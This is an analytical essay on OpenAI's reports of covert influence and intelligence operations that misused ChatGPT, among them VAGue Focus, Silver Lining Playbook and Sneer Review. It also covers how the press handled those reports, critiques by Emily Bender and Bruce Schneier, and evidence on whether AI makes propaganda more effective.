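VAGue Focus resembles this pattern in its foreign consultancy, its interest in government policy and its offers of money, but it also differs considerably. OpenAI reported no job advertisements or trial reports, and the operators wrote directly to people on X. Their offer of $2,000 an hour was also much higher than the usual payments. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* described a supposed Singaporean firm that offered its reporters $300 per article. And where the bulletin describes recruiters who slowly work up to secrets, VAGue Focus already had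 an offer to buy classified documents prepared. OpenAI did not publish the order of the messages, though, so the operators may have been saving that offer for later in a conversation.

The closest match is a case OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 as Silver Lining Playbook. A small set of accounts, again of likely Chinese origin, generated emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly based in Hong Kong, inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The users asked for flattering references to each recipient's background, and in one case uploaded screenshots of a LinkedIn profile so ChatGPT could personalise the message. In every draft, they tried to move the recipient to a video call. One user also asked for help installing live face-swapping software, which could have let an operator appear on such a call as someone else. OpenAI could not tell whether the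 operators had sent the emails and found no evidence that anybody answered.

US investigators have much better evidence in another case. On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 websites, most of them for fake consultancies, that suspected Chinese agents had used to target people with security clearances. According to an FBI affidavit, the scheme began in November 2023, and its organisers used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities. They allegedly paid for reports through accounts in invented names and used cryptocurrency to hide the money's source. If so, they at least managed to buy reports from recruits, which OpenAI couldn't establish for either of its cases. The organisers have denied that any foreign government was involved.

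AI is useful for this work but not essential. FDD (2025) exposed a network of fake firms in September 2025, which it called the Foresight Network. Their websites dated back to 2021, and FDD saw no sign that the network had used AI. The sites were full of grammatical mistakes, and one listed its chief executive as "John Doe". The network still operated for more than three years. FDD inferred that it had probably brought some return, but a bureaucracy can also keep funding a project that achieves nothing.

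The fronts have kept appearing since the FBI's seizures. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (July 2026) described four websites registered earlier that year, all made with the same AI website builder. One listed London and Washington phone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, and its staff page had stray simplified Chinese text. FDD acknowledged that its evidence did not "concretely tie" the sites to Chinese intelligence.

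None of these sources connects VAGue Focus to the other networks. The Justice Department's list of seized websites doesn't include VAG, Focus Lens News, BrightWave or Nimbus Hub. The similarities show that VAGue Focus used a familiar method, but several organisations could use it independently, and criminals could copy it from press coverage.

### Were the operators contractors?

FDD argued that the people behind VAGue Focus were probably contractors or proxies rather than officers of China's Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Its *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025), published on 12 June, cited the operators' low level of expertise and their promotional material.

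The first reason is weak. OpenAI's remark about expertise concerned questions about hacking tools, and an intelligence officer who recruits people may know very little about hacking, while a contractor may know a lot.

The promotional material is better evidence, because government officers have less need to advertise their services than a company does. An attempt to win business would also explain the gap between the grand claims and the nine X accounts. The claims could instead come from an internal report meant to impress a superior, but OpenAI saw the text and thought it resembled marketing.

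This kind of arrangement also has a precedent. In a May 2025 memo, FDD described four fake consultancies that shared a server with Smiao Intelligence, apparently a real Chinese internet services company. An error message on one of the fake sites exposed a database table with "smiao" in its name. FDD concluded that one or more people associated with Smiao had probably created the fake firms for intelligence purposes. That makes it plausible that a private company ran VAGue Focus, but FDD offered no comparable technical evidence in this case.

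OpenAI was more cautious. It said the mix of political comments and commercial marketing in its Philippines case was consistent with a PR firm working for several clients, but it drew no such conclusion about VAGue Focus. One difference is that the Philippine users had also written ordinary marketing material, whereas the VAGue Focus pitches that OpenAI described were all for influence operations and intelligence work.

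FDD also went beyond OpenAI's findings when it named the Chinese government as the likely client. OpenAI did not say who the pitches were for or whether anyone had bought anything, although a government is the obvious customer for a service that recruits intelligence sources. FDD called OpenAI's access to prompts "strong evidence of Beijing's use of proxies". For VAGue Focus, the published evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the operators were probably selling something, whether they already had a government contract or were still looking for their first one.

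## How did Ben Nimmo, the press and critics interpret the findings?

Nimmo's two main points to reporters were that China was running "a growing range of covert operations using a growing range of tactics", and that the operations in the June 2025 report had not generally got more engagement by using AI. "For these operations, better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," he said. Both remarks appear in MTPR's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, a Montana station's copy of an NPR story by Shannon Bond.

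The case studies show a wide range of activity. Even the hackers in the report were interested in social media. According to OpenAI, one worked on code to control a fleet of Android phones, simulating swipes and clicks to post and like content on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter.

It is harder to show that the range was growing. OpenAI publishes selected cases and no totals, so the variety it reports could have increased because investigators looked in more places. Some of the tactics were also old. Uncle Spam's operators had posed as Americans on both sides of politics in 2022, and Chinese intelligence was using fake consultancies by 2018.

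Nimmo's second message fits the low numbers in most of the case studies. Uncle Spam and VAGue Focus got little engagement, and the tweets of an Iran-linked operation in the same report typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes. Sneer Review may be an exception, but its figures are doubtful. The report doesn't compare posts written with and without AI, so it can't show what difference AI made. Uncle Spam comes closest to such a comparison, because Meta had measured the same actor's tiny audience in 2022, but the 2025 accounts were on other platforms and their followers may not have been real.

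Using AI also made the operators easier to investigate. In the job-application fraud case, OpenAI noted that using AI at every step had increased the fraudsters' exposure, because investigators could see the whole workflow. Likewise, Sneer Review's performance review would probably have stayed private if somebody had written it without ChatGPT.

### The press coverage

NPR, Reuters and Dow Jones covered the report on the day it came out. Anna Tong wrote the Reuters story, *OpenAI finds more Chinese groups using ChatGPT for malicious purposes*, and Mauro Orru wrote the one for Dow Jones, *OpenAI Says Significant Number of Recent ChatGPT Misuses Likely Came From China* (2025).

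| Story | Led with | Person quoted | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Propagandists using ChatGPT for posts and performance reviews | Ben Nimmo | None reported |
| Reuters, by Tong | An increasing number of Chinese groups using OpenAI's technology | Nobody | Foreign ministry did not immediately respond |
| Dow Jones, by Orru | Attempted misuse that likely originated in China | Liu Pengyu, Chinese embassy spokesman | Embassy statement |

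The worst error was in a photo caption in the NPR story. It said that OpenAI had taken down ten influence operations and that four were "likely run by the Chinese government". The ten cases included malware, a scam and job fraud, and OpenAI had judged only that four of them likely originated in China, a much weaker claim. The article itself described the origin correctly.

The article had smaller problems. It said OpenAI published the report on Wednesday, but 5 June was a Thursday. It also reported that VAGue Focus's marketing claims matched its online activity, but left out OpenAI's qualification that this activity was very small in scale. Readers could therefore mistake nine X accounts and a website for a substantial spying business.

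Tong said near the top that the operations were generally small. But she quoted one tweet as criticism of Trump's tariffs when it was an argument against foreign aid. The tweet complained that tariffs had made imports expensive while the government "splurges on overseas aid". It seems to be one of the Sneer Review posts that used the tariffs to argue for closing USAID, which was Trump's own policy. Tong's reference to an "increasing number" of groups also goes further than Nimmo's quoted remark, which was about the range of operations. The written report gives no count over time.

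Orru was the most careful of the three. He described the ten cases as a sample, included OpenAI's warning about the user who claimed to work for the Propaganda Department, and disclosed that Dow Jones's owner, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. The headline is less careful, since four out of ten selected cases are weak evidence about misuse in general.

Liu told Dow Jones that cyberspace is "highly virtual, difficult to trace, and has diverse actors", and called for evidence instead of "groundless speculation". In the quoted remarks, Liu did not dispute any particular case. Liu had a point about tracing, since OpenAI could not establish who had ordered the operations. But text from ChatGPT had appeared in public posts, so there was evidence that the operations existed.

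### Emily Bender's objections

None of the three stories quoted an independent researcher. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter, that the NPR story's only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. Bender was right that attributing the claims to OpenAI, as NPR did, isn't enough. Reporters had no access to the prompts, but they could have asked TikTok or X about the accounts, or asked an outside expert to look at the published screenshots.

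Bender also called the framing "extremely Sinophobic". She argued that it presents China, and by extension all Chinese people, as the enemy. She also argued that this helps OpenAI lobby against regulation, since AI companies often warn that American rules would help China win.

OpenAI was fairly open about the connection with its lobbying. The report's executive summary refers to the company's submission to the US government's AI Action Plan and presents the bans as part of building "democratic AI". That is a good reason to be suspicious of which cases OpenAI publicises and how it describes them, but not to think the cases are false, and six of the ten were not on OpenAI's list of Chinese cases. The charge of hostility to Chinese people in general is weaker, because they are often the victims of these operations. Some of the makers of Reversed Front, the game that Sneer Review attacked, come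 from Hong Kong and mainland China.

Bender also held OpenAI responsible because the operators used its product. Her post rejected the excuse that they could have used another company's, because OpenAI had pushed the rest of the industry to build similar tools. She added that OpenAI had refused to watermark its text with a hidden statistical pattern that would identify it as AI-generated. A watermark could have helped TikTok and X find longer posts, but it would have done little against Sneer Review's short comments, because a detector needs a reasonable amount of text to find the pattern. Bender is still right that closing accounts after the fact does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility for what its product made easy.

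Bender thought the focus on foreign propaganda also drew attention away from other harms, such as fraud and chatbots that worsen mental health crises. The report did cover fraud in two of its ten cases. It did not cover mental health because its subject was deliberate misuse, but a company that chooses which harms to investigate publicly will probably prefer those caused by outsiders.

### Who should see the conversations?

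Bender's most important objection was to surveillance. OpenAI can search users' conversations without a warrant, and those conversations may contain private information about people who have never used ChatGPT. She argued that by presenting this as work in the national interest, the company takes on a government function without the limits placed on a government. OpenAI could reply that it has to look for abuse to stop it. But the June report did not explain how investigators choose which accounts to read, or how many innocent users' conversations they see.

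FDD's June 2025 policy brief, which argued that VAGue Focus was probably the work of contractors, also proposed a formal partnership between AI companies and the US government. Companies would share operators' methods and the email addresses and phone numbers attached to their accounts. Agencies could use this information to prosecute people or seize websites, and would give companies information to help their own investigations. FDD acknowledged that some sharing may already happen, and noted that the government has similar arrangements with companies for other cyber threats.

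This could help with VAGue Focus in particular, because OpenAI could not tell whether anybody had received the offers to buy classified documents, and the FBI could ask the supposed recipients. But the brief did not mention warrants, privacy or what would happen to the data of people wrongly suspected. A partnership without rules on these would make Bender's problem worse.

By August 2025, the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). OpenAI has continued to share some cases with the government. It told the authorities about two operations it exposed in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

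### Bruce Schneier's prediction

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called reports like OpenAI's a "brief" window into how malicious actors use AI. He wrote that the previous year's models had not been good enough for this work and that by the next year the operators would run models on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see them.

He was wrong about the past. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) documented a Russian-linked website that had used an OpenAI model to rewrite news articles since September 2023.

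His prediction was partly right. Some of the Chinese hackers in the June 2025 report were already using ChatGPT for help with running DeepSeek locally. That August, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models on ordinary hardware could produce coherent political messages in the voice of an invented persona, and that no human was needed to evaluate the messages. The "cyber special operations" reports that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 described teams experimenting with locally run Chinese models.

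But some operators kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had caught two more Chinese groups by June 2026. In August, it banned accounts behind a Russian operation (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian operation and an Iranian one. These cases don't show how many other operators had left, because OpenAI can't count people who no longer use its models.

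The activity OpenAI sees may also be changing. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators exposed in October mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material. The "cyber special operations" user also mostly used ChatGPT for help with paperwork. If this pattern continues, OpenAI may still learn a lot about how operations work but find it harder to match its records to public posts.

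### Does AI help influence operations?

The best evidence for Nimmo's view is the batch of Rybar-linked tweets that OpenAI described in February 2026. The number of views each tweet got seemed to depend on the account's follower count. In a romance scam described in the same report, targeted advertising seemed to be a main source of engagement. AI-generated text doesn't attract an audience by itself. But ChatGPT wrote all the tweets in the batch, so comparing them can't show whether human writers would have done better or worse.

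The NBC News story *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports a similar assessment from Graphika, Nimmo's former employer. Its researchers studied nine state-linked operations and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI, often with poor results.

OpenAI's evidence is limited because it includes only operations that OpenAI caught, often at an early stage. Sneer Review might have found a larger audience if it had run for another six months. More successful operations may also be better at avoiding detection.

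Some later cases reached more people. In February 2026, OpenAI put two operations at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale because news websites had published their articles. One user, probably in Russia, generated long articles about African politics. News sites in Africa published many articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen but apparently did not exist. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em-dashes. AI probably helped here, because it produced articles that editors were willing to publish.

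The Russian operation from October 2026 got even further. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI placed it in Category Five, OpenAI's first case at that level. But AI seems to have been a small part of its success. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was the employees' own research.

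The website that Wack and colleagues studied, DCWeekly, allows a better test because it switched to AI partway through. The site posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023 it mostly copied stories word for word from other sites, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date it had a model rewrite articles with a chosen political slant. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November and compared the two periods:

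- The site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before the change.
- It covered a wider range of topics, including more about crime and guns.
- In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, articles about the war in Ukraine were persuasive in both periods. The older ones were slightly more so, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- Participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

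So AI didn't make the individual articles more persuasive, which fits Nimmo's view. But it let DCWeekly publish far more of them without becoming less convincing, and the AI versions were being compared with articles that people had written. Most of the articles served to make DCWeekly look like a real news site, which helped it spread invented stories. Members of Congress repeated one of these, which said that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Counting likes on the AI-written articles would not capture this benefit.

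The study is limited because other things may have changed at the site when it adopted AI, and its costs are unknown. The participants also read articles that the researchers gave them, whereas most people never saw Uncle Spam's posts. The same caution applies to the experiments that *InfoOps Bench* (2026) cites as proof that AI-generated content can change attitudes at scale.

*Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared data on influence operations from 2016 and 2024 and found that they had shifted from repeating messages in bulk to using more targeted and varied ones. One would expect this shift if operators had started using AI, but the study could not establish that AI caused it.

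Nimmo's claim holds up if it means that AI has not solved the problem of finding an audience, but that does not mean AI is useless to operators who already have one.

### The data centre and tariff campaigns

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI published a report on two more groups of likely Chinese origin. The groups were criticising the American AI industry, which made the subject awkward for the company.

The first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy, instructing the model to show Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI also connected this group to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. It based this on how the accounts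 interacted, since none of the posts about stolen data appeared to come from its models.

The first group's work reports were more revealing than anything OpenAI had published from Sneer Review. One described a plan for Facebook in which operators would build believable personas around everyday life, have the accounts interact with each other, and mix ordinary posts with paid advertising. They would also test topics and formats, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closed the main ones. The plan suggests that the operators understood the need to build an audience, though OpenAI found no evidence that they had succeeded.

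OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. The published report gives no separate rating for the data centre campaign, but CyberScoop's *'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the two campaigns received ratings of 1 and 2.

Nimmo avoided blaming China for Americans' opposition to data centres. "The debate existed already," he told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. The article cited a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them. Nimmo told CyberScoop that people on both sides sincerely held reasonable views, and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the campaign succeeded.

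The Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*. As in 2025, the embassy's quoted reply did not address the evidence.

Others were less careful than Nimmo. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) implied that the accounts had an effect, which OpenAI had not found. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* reported that US congressman John Moolenaar used the occasion to accuse the Chinese Communist Party of working to divide Americans. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) instead noted in its headline that the campaign had used facts that "happen to be true".

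OpenAI needs data centres for its business, and CyberScoop pointed out that it is "not a neutral party". Bender's objection about framing is therefore stronger here than it was in 2025. OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns that hardly anyone noticed, and described their targets as a foundation of American technological leadership. It said the campaigns mattered because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions. That is a legitimate reason to publish, but the report also made it easy for supporters of data centres to associate their opponents with China, even though Nimmo had warned against that conclusion.
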